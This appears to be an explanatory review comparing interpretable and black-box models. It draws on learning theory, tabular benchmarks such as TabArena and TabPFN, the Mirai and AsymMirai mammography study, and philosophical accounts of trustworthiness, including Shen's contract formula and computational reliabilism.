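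A model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best model. Restricting the class to interpretable models can't reduce approximation error, because the best interpretable model also belongs to the larger class. It can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise in the data. The restriction lowers accuracy only if it increases approximation error by more than it reduces estimation error.

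Suppose the best black box has 10% error, but with 1,000 records the analyst ends up with one that has 16%. The best interpretable model has 13% error, and the analyst gets one with 14%, so the interpretable model is more accurate by two points. In a standard bound, estimation error (the gap between the model the analyst gets and the best one of its type) shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If it does so here, 100,000 records will cut each gap to a tenth, leaving the black box with 10.6% error and the interpretable model with 13.1%. The black box is then more accurate by 2.5 points on the same problem. This fits the review described earlier, in which neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets.

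When a class contains a nearly perfect model, estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of records. A black box may then have lower approximation error than an interpretable model and also learn quickly. This gives some independent support to Rudin's view that black boxes do best on problems with little noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate interpretable model exists but is too hard to find. The true rule has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all be true. No efficient algorithm can reliably learn a rule in this form from data unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is widely believed to be false. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent but longer rule, made up of many three-way "or" statements that must all be true. With 20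 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 such statements to consider, and the final rule may contain too many of them for anyone to follow. The analyst may therefore end up with an unreadable rule even though a readable one would be just as accurate.

That difficulty is also a worst case. Rudin reports that modern algorithms find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, so the difficulty may rarely matter for models of that size.

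### The price of interpretability

If no interpretable model is close enough, the hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would give up for each degree of interpretability. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) calculates this by treating a model as a series of steps that a person could follow, such as adding one coefficient at a time. A model is easier to understand if it takes few steps and the partial model after each step predicts well.

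They combine these two qualities in one formula, the sum of γ^k × c(k) over all steps, where c(k) is the error after step k. A lower sum means a more interpretable model. A large γ favours models with few steps, and a small γ favours models whose early steps are accurate. The analyst then finds the lowest error available at each level of interpretability, and the resulting curve shows how much accuracy must be given up for more interpretability.

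One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best two-step model has an error of 0.25, but its first step, which uses height alone, has an error of 1.13. An alternative minimizes the error at each step in turn, with errors of 0.42 and then 0.39. With γ = 1, the totals are 1.38 for the best model and 0.81 for the alternative, so the alternative is more interpretable, but choosing it raises the final error by 0.14. With γ = 10, the totals are 36.3 and 43.2, so the more accurate model is also the more interpretable. The data and both models are the same in each case, so whether interpretability reduces accuracy here depends entirely on the choice of γ.

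Bertsimas and colleagues built an interpretable linear model of test scores in California schools that was nearly as accurate as the best possible linear model. Their starting model used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122. In four steps, they added average income, revised the lunch coefficient, added the share of English learners, and added spending per pupil, which reduced the error to 0.097. The lowest possible error for a linear model was 0.095. They did not compare their model with a black box on these data, so the example does not show how much accuracy a school district would lose by refusing to use one.

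### Limits of an existence proof

Even if a hospital knows that an accurate simple model exists, it still has to find that model and may not be able to understand it. In the theorem of Semenova and colleagues, a class of models is simple if it is small or can fit few patterns. A class containing only two enormous neural networks is therefore very simple, though no doctor could follow either of them. The theorem helps with interpretability only if the analyst chooses a simple class whose models people can follow.

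Membership in the Rashomon set is also a poor guide to how a model will behave when conditions change. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an external risk rating raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised their losses by 3% and 23% respectively. The two models score almost equally well on the test data, but if the external rating became unreliable, the boosted trees' performance would decline much more. A lender choosing between two black boxes with equal scores faces the same problem.

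The theorem also cannot show that no accurate interpretable model exists. If its assumptions fail, the hospital has no guarantee either way. For small classes of models, an exhaustive search can determine whether an accurate one exists. Rudin and colleagues describe an algorithm called TreeFARMS that finds every decision tree whose error, plus a penalty for size, is below a chosen limit. If the hospital sets the limit to allow trees of up to ten leaves within two points of its black box, and the search finds none, no such tree exists for its training data. The hospital would still have to try scorecards and additive models before concluding that the accuracy gap is real.

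## Benchmark comparisons of interpretable and black-box models

The best-known comparison between a black box and an interpretable model is between COMPAS and Rudin's three-rule list for Broward County, which have similar error rates. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) measured COMPAS's accuracy using records from the same county. COMPAS correctly predicted recidivism for 65.4% of defendants, and a logistic regression using only age and number of prior convictions did so for 66.8%.

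COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, so this result doesn't show whether a more complex model predicts better. Dressel and Farid also trained a nonlinear support vector machine, which is too complicated to follow, on seven inputs. Its accuracy was 65.2%, no better than the 66.6% of a logistic regression with the same inputs, but every model misclassified about a third of the defendants. Rearrest is a noisy outcome, and simple models should do well on noisy outcomes. Finding out how often simple models match complex ones elsewhere requires a benchmark, in which researchers run many methods on many datasets under the same conditions.

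### Additive models on ordinary tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared interpretable and black-box models on 20 datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. Half the datasets had yes-or-no outcomes and half had numerical ones. The interpretable models were seven kinds of generalized additive model, linear or logistic regression, and decision trees. The five black boxes were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two kinds of neural network. The additive models achieved competitive accuracy, according to the summary by Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Kruschel and colleagues also scored how easy the models were to interpret, using six properties such as how few inputs a model uses and how smooth its curves are.

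Twenty datasets is a small sample, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216. It compares nine interpretable methods for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, using more than 700,000 training runs. For numerical outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and symbolic regression usually led. The EBM is an additive model that an algorithm builds in many small steps, one input at a time. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not predict which method would win.

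That benchmark included no black-box models, so it cannot measure the performance gap, but it does affect how an analyst should look for one. A hospital that tries only one interpretable method on a yes-or-no problem and finds it much worse than boosted trees may have picked the wrong interpretable method. Methods designed to produce compact models also took much longer to train, which gives a busy analyst a reason to stop comparing methods early.

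Dimitriadis and colleagues made the largest direct comparison. They built an additive model from splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces) and ran it on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes, and 7th of 32 both for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with more than two categories. They did not tune its settings, while the other methods had extensive tuning, so a tuned version might rank higher.

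It is less clear that a person could follow this model. It has a term for every pair of inputs, so a dataset with 20 inputs gives 20 curves and 190 two-way surfaces. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that a version without the pairs did worse, and that some curves had pronounced bends in regions with no data to support them. A doctor could notice that such a bend had no patient data behind it, which is an advantage over a neural network, but checking 190 surfaces for this is much more work than reading a scorecard.

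The published scores allow a comparison with LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree model, on 22 of the datasets. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. On ordinary test data, the spline model had the higher R² on 15 of the 22. Where it lost, the gap was usually 0.03 or less, but on kin8nm, a simulation of a robot arm, it scored 0.611 and LightGBM scored 0.824. The position of the arm's end depends on many joint angles at once, which the spline model cannot represent because it cannot combine more than two inputs at a time.

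### A test under distribution shift

Dimitriadis and colleagues also asked which model's performance would drop more when the data changed. Smooth curves might give sensible predictions in regions with no training examples, whereas boosted trees predict a constant value within each small region. To test this, they needed datasets whose training data left out part of the input range.

The researchers made the holes with a search algorithm. For each dataset, it reserved a connected region in the middle of the data for testing and left the rest for training. A simple model fitted to the training cases then predicted the ones in the hole. The algorithm moved and reshaped the hole to make those predictions as bad as possible, and the researchers kept the hardest versions. They then trained the spline model and LightGBM on the same data and measured how far each one's R² fell.

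The spline model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. The researchers resampled the 22 results 10,000 times to estimate the chance of so large an advantage arising by luck, which gave p = 0.006. A conventional t-test gave p = 0.023.

The average advantage is larger than the typical one because two datasets supply about 62% of the total. Without them, the mean falls to 0.10. On one, a dataset of laptop prices, the spline model's R² in the hole was −0.01 and LightGBM's was −2.36. Predicting the average price for every laptop would have been at least as accurate as either model, so neither was useful there despite the large gap between them. The evidence for the spline model is more convincing on the other dataset, treasury, where it kept an R² of 0.90 while LightGBM fell to −0.28.

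The choice of datasets matters more. The researchers began with 40 and dropped those on which both models scored below zero in the hole, since both had failed. On two of the dropped datasets, both about computer processors, the spline model's R² was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6. Adding these two back would turn the spline model's average advantage of 0.247 into an average disadvantage of about 13.6. R² has no lower limit, so its average is a poor summary either way, and the 18 wins out of 22 are sturdier evidence. But a smooth curve can evidently be very wrong outside its data, and a hospital would care about that even if it were rare.

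The test also covers only one kind of change, in which new cases come from an unfamiliar region but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The X-ray network that had learned to read the word "portable" would instead fail because a pattern that held in its training hospitals would stop holding. Dimitriadis and colleagues left that kind of shift for later work, along with yes-or-no outcomes and categorical inputs. For most of the datasets, the simple model used to choose the hole predicted by averaging nearby cases. LightGBM works somewhat similarly, so a hole that was hard for one may have been likely to be hard for the other.

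### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have replaced LightGBM as the strongest black-box models on ordinary tables. Users can apply them to a new table without further training. Prior Labs released one such model, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026. It has 220 million parameters and was trained on synthetic tables.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous version, explains how such a model predicts. The user supplies the training cases with their known outcomes, together with the new cases. The network turns each row of the table into a list of numbers and compares the new rows with the training rows. For a classification, it then gives every training case a weight and takes the weighted average of their outcomes:

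p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if training patient i died and 0 otherwise, and the weights α add up to 1. If the network gave three earlier patients weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third had died, the predicted risk would be 70%. This final step is easy to follow, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps it. The model is still a black box because the weights come from many layers of computation that nobody can follow. A doctor could learn which earlier patients counted most but not why the network treated them as similar.

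TabArena, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new methods, ranks TabPFN-3.5 and the EBM on the same leaderboard. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, artificial data, images turned into tables, and anything with fewer than 500 training cases. They gave the EBM a fair chance by trying up to 200 settings within ranges its developers had supplied and letting some of its runs exceed the one-hour limit set for other methods.

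*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 99-entry leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026. TabPFN-3.5 ranked 4th and the best EBM ranked 58th.

| Entry | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (1st) | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (4th) | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, several combined | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
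| EBM, several combined (58th) | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, several combined | Many trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear, several combined | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

In Elo, a rating system from chess, a method gains points by having a lower error than another method on the same data. A 400-point lead means that it should win ten times out of eleven. TabPFN-3.5 leads the best EBM by 605 points, so the EBM should win about 3% of the time. The EBM still rates higher than tuned random forests, which are black boxes. The best EBM entry combines several EBMs, which makes it harder to read than a single one, but the single tuned EBM is only 34 points behind.

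### From ranks to errors

An Elo rating counts how often a method wins, regardless of the margin. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that this gives every dataset equal influence even when the scores are on different scales, which is partly why the maintainers chose it. But a method that always loses narrowly gets the same rating as one that always loses badly, and the interpretability-first rule depends on the margin.

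Improvability is more useful for this. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. Cheng and colleagues report an improvability of 22.1% for the best EBM and 9.2% for TabPFN-3.5 on the 38 classification datasets. If those averages applied to a single dataset on which the EBM's AUC was 0.80, and error was measured as 1 minus AUC, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.84 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.83. TabPFN-3.5 would then rank about three more pairs of patients correctly out of every 100 than the EBM would. That gap is much smaller than a difference of 54 places on a leaderboard suggests, although the conversion is rough because an average of percentages need not describe any actual dataset.

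Percentages can also mislead, as the individual scores from the first version of TabArena show. These scores date from mid-2025, when the latest TabPFN was version 2, which could not handle the larger tables. The eight datasets below illustrate the range but are not a representative sample.

| Dataset | Score | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFN version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | AUC | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
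| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | not run |
| Bank marketing | AUC | 0.763 | 0.766 | not run |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | not run |
| Heart-attack complications | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.445 | 0.453 | 0.433 |
| Concrete strength | Typical error | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Aerofoil noise | Typical error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |

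LightGBM's AUC is 0.009 higher than the EBM's on both the German credit and airline satisfaction datasets. That difference reduces error by 4% for credit and 64% for the airline, because the airline models are already nearly perfect. Prior Labs describe a similar effect with their own model, which they say trails a competitor on average improvability mainly because of two datasets where AUCs exceed 0.997 and tiny differences become large percentages.

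On the credit data, the 0.009 gap is also less than half the typical variation between random splits, which was about 0.02, so a lender with one test set could easily find the two models in the opposite order. On the aerofoil data, however, the EBM's typical error is 1.94 decibels and TabPFN's is 1.07, a difference an engineer would notice.

The pattern fits Rudin's argument about noise. The interpretable model is within 0.01 of the best at predicting whether someone will repay a loan or respond to a bank's phone call, which depends on many things the datasets don't record. The EBM is far behind at predicting the sound level of an aerofoil in a wind tunnel, which follows from the aerofoil's shape and the air speed. Rudin also predicted that neural networks could not make real progress on noisy problems. That still held in 2025, at least on these lending and marketing datasets, where TabICL,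 another foundation model, reached 0.788 for credit-card default and 0.764 for bank marketing. The October 2026 leaderboard gives only averages over datasets, so it doesn't show whether the newer models have changed this.

The average gap has grown. The best EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% when Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in June 2025 to 20.6% sixteen months later. Part of the increase comes from the measure, which compares a model with the best method on each dataset. With 99 entries instead of a few dozen, one is more likely to do unusually well on any given dataset. But the newest foundation models also beat the leading methods of 2025 by a wide margin. A hospital that found in 2025 that its interpretable model was within two points of the best may need to repeat the check.

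### New hospitals, later years and clinical data

All of TabArena's datasets suit a random split, in which test cases come from the same source as training cases. A hospital more often needs predictions about patients who arrive after the training data ends, or about patients at a site that supplied none of that data. BeyondArena, a 2026 benchmark of 142 datasets, includes both situations and uses the term "grouped" for data of the second kind.

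Earlier foundation models did well on random splits but fell behind tuned conventional methods on grouped and time-ordered data. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5 narrows this gap but does not close it. Combinations of tuned multilayer perceptrons, an older and simpler type of neural network, still have the highest ratings on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. TabPFN-3.5 matches them on datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The comparison is not quite even, because Prior Labs gave their model each case's group on some grouped datasets, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure.

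These results don't favor interpretable models, because the methods that remain competitive with TabPFN-3.5 are also black boxes. The only clearly interpretable entries among the 41 methods on BeyondArena's October 2026 leaderboard are linear models, and they do badly. For classification, the best linear entry has an improvability of 31.0%, compared with 13.3% for TabPFN-3.5 and 21.6% for LightGBM. The leaderboard includes no EBM, and it does not measure how a good additive model compares with a foundation model at a new hospital, which is close to what Steinle's question requires.

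Black boxes have less of an advantage on clinical tables than the overall ranking suggests. On the heart-attack dataset, two of the three foundation models that Erickson and colleagues tested in 2025 had losses of 0.465 and 0.481, worse than both tuned boosted trees and the EBM. Only TabPFN, after tuning, did better than both. On a well-known diabetes dataset, the EBM's AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.837 for LightGBM and 0.835 for CatBoost. Both datasets are small, and the foundation models have improved since. Still, a hospital with data on a few hundred or a few thousand patients has no good reason to assume a large gap before trying an EBM.

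### Medical images and bird photographs

Rudin and colleagues recommend interpretable neural networks for images, and Rudin took part in one of the clearest tests of that advice, a comparison of Mirai with a simplified version called AsymMirai. Mirai is a neural network that uses a woman's mammograms to estimate her risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers, which detect features in the image, and replaces the rest with a single measure of how much the tissue in one breast differs from the tissue at the same place in the other. A radiologist can see which place produced the score.

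In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) compared the black-box model Mirai with the interpretable model AsymMirai on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. Mirai's AUC was 0.84 and AsymMirai's was 0.79 for cancer within one year, and 0.71 and 0.66 for cancer within five years. The loss of 0.05 is close to the 0.063 that Singh and colleagues reported for radiology in general, but here readers can check what the interpretable model was. AsymMirai is only partly interpretable, since nobody can follow how its early layers distinguish two pieces of tissue.

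Translating the 0.05 difference in AUC into missed cancers requires choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. Suppose each model flags 10% of the women who will not develop cancer within a year, and the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width. Mirai would then flag about 55% of the women who will develop cancer, and AsymMirai about 44%.

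| | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 women who develop cancer | 450 | 556 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 women screened, if 6 develop cancer | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The interpretable model would miss about 106 more cancers among every 1,000 women who will develop cancer, or about six more among every 10,000 women screened. A hospital could reasonably find the first figure alarming and the second tolerable, even though both describe the same difference. A program that screens a million women a year would miss about 600 more cancers annually.

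Despite that loss, AsymMirai has an advantage over Mirai because it highlights the tissue behind its score. For the 183 patients in whom it highlighted the same tissue in mammograms from different years, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. The group is tiny, so the result needs repeating in a larger one. If it held up, radiologists could use the highlighted tissue to tell when to rely on AsymMirai's score, and could use Mirai for the remaining patients.

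Outside medicine, the loss of accuracy from using interpretable networks has often been smaller. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that identify bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. They were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that first predicts named features, such as wing color, and then identifies the species from those features alone. Its error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, a network that used the same method, with features such as joint narrowing, graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary one.

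The knee result depended on doctors having already labelled those features in thousands of X-rays. They can't do that when nobody knows which features matter, as may be true of tissue that will become cancerous in four years. A large performance gap is also most likely to remain in such cases after a serious attempt to close it.

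## Philosophical arguments for defining trustworthiness by behaviour

Several philosophers and computer scientists define a model as trustworthy if it performs well enough where people will use it. On their definitions, knowing how the model works is at most one kind of evidence that it is trustworthy. A hospital that has searched hard for an accurate interpretable model and not found one can still ask whether a black box meets this standard.

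### Trust in reasoning and trust in results

Under the contract-based definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its results. Trust based on reasoning requires a person to understand how the model decides and recognise it as a good way to decide. The paper compares a doctor who cites respectable studies with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. A black box can warrant only trust based on results. Trust based on reasoning is also limited, because a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree on a specialist subject without knowing whether the steps are sensible.

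Test results deserve only as much trust as the test itself. The paper lists three assumptions behind any such test: the cases are representative and correctly labelled, the world has not changed much since, and the score measures what was promised in the contract.

It also describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. An explanation then shows that the model is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others. If it is right about 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other half, a user who knows this can accept its answers for the first half, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time. The explanation was useful, but an analyst could have found the same pattern without it by scoring the two halves separately.

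### Shen's formula

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turned the idea of a contract into a probability. In slightly simplified notation:

trustworthiness = P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

- f is the model, which Shen treats as a function that always gives the same output for the same input.
- D is the kind of data the model will meet in use.
- T is a set of tasks. Each one is a calculation that scores some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as its error rate.
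- S is the rule for success. It gives 1 if the scores meet the agreed standard and 0 if they do not.
- B is all the available evidence about the model's behaviour, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a hospital requires that a model miss no more than 5% of the patients who need intensive care, and that its miss rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. D is next year's patients at that hospital, T calculates the overall miss rate and the difference between men and women, and S is 1 only if both limits hold. The formula gives the probability, on the present evidence, that both will hold.

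Shen calls each item in B a behaviour certificate, a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the model behaves. Some certificates come from running the model, and others from its design, such as a proof that the order of the inputs cannot affect the output. Shen would grade each on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it bears on the contract, and whether people can understand it. A common mistake with early medical models was to test at one hospital and conclude that the model would work at another.

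Shen's definition differs from the one it builds on because its probability is the assessor's own judgement. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats a model as able or unable to keep the contract, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Under Shen's formula, two hospitals with different evidence can correctly give the same model different scores, and an excellent model that nobody has tested may get a low score. This suits hospitals because they can act only on the evidence they have.

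### Running a model and reading it

Shen's paper argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both. It distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know the model exists. At level 1, they know of it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. A contract concerns only the model's behaviour, which anyone at level 2 can observe on any task. Shen therefore concludes that level 2 is enough for trust, even if people cannot see how the model works.

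The argument doesn't adequately distinguish observing a model's predictions from knowing whether they are correct. A clinic can run Mirai, a black-box model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, on a thousand women today, but it must wait five years to learn which of them develop cancer. Shen allows for contracts that nobody can test directly, but the assessor must then infer the model's behaviour from substitute data, which is weaker evidence than the word "sufficient" suggests.

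In the body of the paper, Shen also narrows the claim that running the model is necessary, limiting it to "many real problems". Reading is enough for a short program, but programmers test long ones as well as reading them, and some programs behave in ways nobody can determine without running them. Shen concedes that knowledge of a model's insides can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. Anyone can read Rudin's three-part arrest rule and work out what it will predict for any defendant, but checking whether those predictions come true takes data, even for the simplest model.

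Shen's conclusion about weak models answers Steinle's question most directly. If a black box clearly meets the contract better than a transparent model, the black box is more trustworthy. In the earlier hospital example, the black box is wrong for 10% of patients and the scorecard is wrong for 20%. If the contract allows 15% and the tests represent the hospital's patients well, the black box scores close to 1 and the scorecard close to 0.

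If the contract allows 25%, however, both models score close to 1. S records only whether a model passes, so the formula no longer favours either. The hospital would need another reason to choose, and being able to read the scorecard might be one. The answer therefore depends on where the hospital sets the standard, much as the interpretability-first rule depends on the margin.

### Computational reliabilism

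Philosophers of science reached a similar position by studying computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) asked how scientists could be justified in believing a simulation's results. They started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, even if the owner does not know how the machine works. A good cup made by luck on an unreliable machine does not make another good cup likely.

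Computational reliabilism applies this to computers: a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it. Goldman's theory does not require any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require it, and say that the evidence must itself come from methods people have reason to trust. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They name four sources of evidence:

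1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more of the population affected.
3. A history of successes and failures with the same techniques.
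4. Expert knowledge, both in building the model and in judging whether its results are plausible.

They consider expert knowledge weak by itself and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure either. A hospital could not use the theory to decide whether to use a black box that has passed validation but worries its specialists.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the system is reliable. They also argue that explanations would not solve the problem of opacity, because a program that explains dose-AI is another algorithm that doctors would need a reason to trust. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a scorecard, which needs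 no second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, pointed out that the article says in one place that reliability does not require transparency and in another that it does. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) repeated that nobody has to look inside the algorithm, and added that the list of indicators can be extended.

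### An accurate classifier that counts as unreliable

The later version of the theory is harder to describe as a definition by behaviour. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, connection to established science, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including roughly 1,120 of people with no convictions. Durán reports an AUC of 0.954 but describes it as about 95% accuracy, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

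Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any accepted theory of crime. That judgement is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network were right about 95% of people wherever anyone used it, it would meet that definition.

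Someone who defines trustworthiness purely by behaviour can reject the face classifier without mentioning theories of crime. About 40% of the photographs in its dataset showed people who were convicted or wanted, a far higher share than in most populations. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of each group, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent. The photographs of the two groups might also have differed in ways unrelated to faces.

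Durán's requirement still makes sense as advice about evidence. When nothing else people know supports a result, the test is the only evidence for it, and a flaw in the test is more likely to go unnoticed. In Durán's example of a better case, the system BenevolentAI used known links between genes, diseases and drugs to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and that debate informed further laboratory work. Scientists relied heavily on their understanding of how the disease and the drug worked to assess the suggestion, even if nobody needed to follow every step of the program.

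A more recent paper, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), extends the theory to people and AI systems working together. It treats complementarity, a team's ability to do better than either member alone, as another indicator of reliability. A doctor's understanding could then count as part of a reliable process even when it does not include how the model works.

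### The argument from drugs

Doctors rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues from this that medical AI does not need to be explainable if rigorous tests show that it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes most uses of black boxes in medicine, calls this the best objection to its own case. It cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons researchers still cannot explain.

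The second half of the argument, as *The Deception of Certainty* summarises it, is that the causal theories behind some treatments later turned out to be wrong. A convincing explanation can therefore mislead. London concludes that careful testing is often a better guide to causes than the theories meant to explain the results. If doctors had insisted on understanding how a treatment works before using it, patients would have gone without lithium.

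London's argument, like the comparison with pills in the replies to Hinton, counts against banning whatever doctors cannot explain. It gives less support to any particular black box, because the evidence for a modern drug normally includes trials that follow what happens to patients, whereas most tests of a model only compare its predictions with recorded answers. A good score on old data may not meet London's own standard of rigorous empirical testing.

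Drug trial results also tend to generalise better than results for models. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the reply that doctors can often apply a drug trial's results outside the trial, while a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can remove this second difference by refusing updates, but its patients, equipment and record-keeping will still change.

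### What 300 successful tests establish

Suppose specialists check the doses that dose-AI calculates for 300 randomly chosen patients and find no mistakes. If the system failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 correct doses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate it would be smaller. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, even if nobody knows how the system works.

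In Shen's terms, an assessor who initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would now assign a probability of about 95% to dose-AI failing at most 1% of the time. Shen recommends a more pessimistic starting point, which would lower that probability, because models often learn shortcuts that work only in testing. The tests must also be independent, so 300 doses for ten very similar patients would be much weaker evidence.

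Now suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients are children and that all 300 tests were on adults. The bound for adults is still about 1%, but there is no evidence about children, so in the worst case dose-AI fails for every child. The bound for all patients is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.9%.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 300 on a random sample of all patients | 1.0% |
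| 300 on adults, none on children | 10.9% |
| 30,000 on adults, none on children | 10.0% |
| 300 on adults, 30 on children | 1.8% |

The confidence is 95% in the first three rows and about 90% in the last, which combines two separate bounds. Thirty tests on children improve the guarantee far more than 29,700 more on adults. A random sample of 26 patients would give the same bound as the 300 tests that left children out.

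Dose-AI is unlikely to get every child's dose wrong. But a hospital that assumes it will do better has to base that assumption on something other than the tests, such as knowledge of how children's bodies process the drug.

None of this refutes defining trustworthiness by behaviour. Shen's formula includes the data the model will be used on, so tests on adults are weak evidence for a contract that covers children. The obvious remedy is to test the model on children too, but somebody has to think of doing so. Nobody would have thought to test Rudin's X-ray network on images without the word "portable" until they suspected that the network was relying on the word.

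Shen accepts that interpretability can provide useful evidence of trustworthiness, but does not treat it as part of what trustworthiness means. In Shen's view, looking inside a model is much better at exposing its weaknesses than at establishing that it will succeed. For example, one analysis found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which suggests testing it on sauce without a spoon.

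### When conditions change

A record can also go out of date, even if it covers every kind of patient. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory raises the risk in one postcode, and the system correctly treats doubtful scans from there as signs of severe disease. Five years later the factory closes, the extra risk disappears, and the system begins to overestimate the severity of cancers there.

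Tracking patients' outcomes might not reveal overtreatment. A patient who recovers from surgery for a tumour that would never have caused harm looks like a success, so the failure rate could rise without showing in the record. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can expose this kind of overtreatment, and that the indicators Durán and Jongsma propose cannot.

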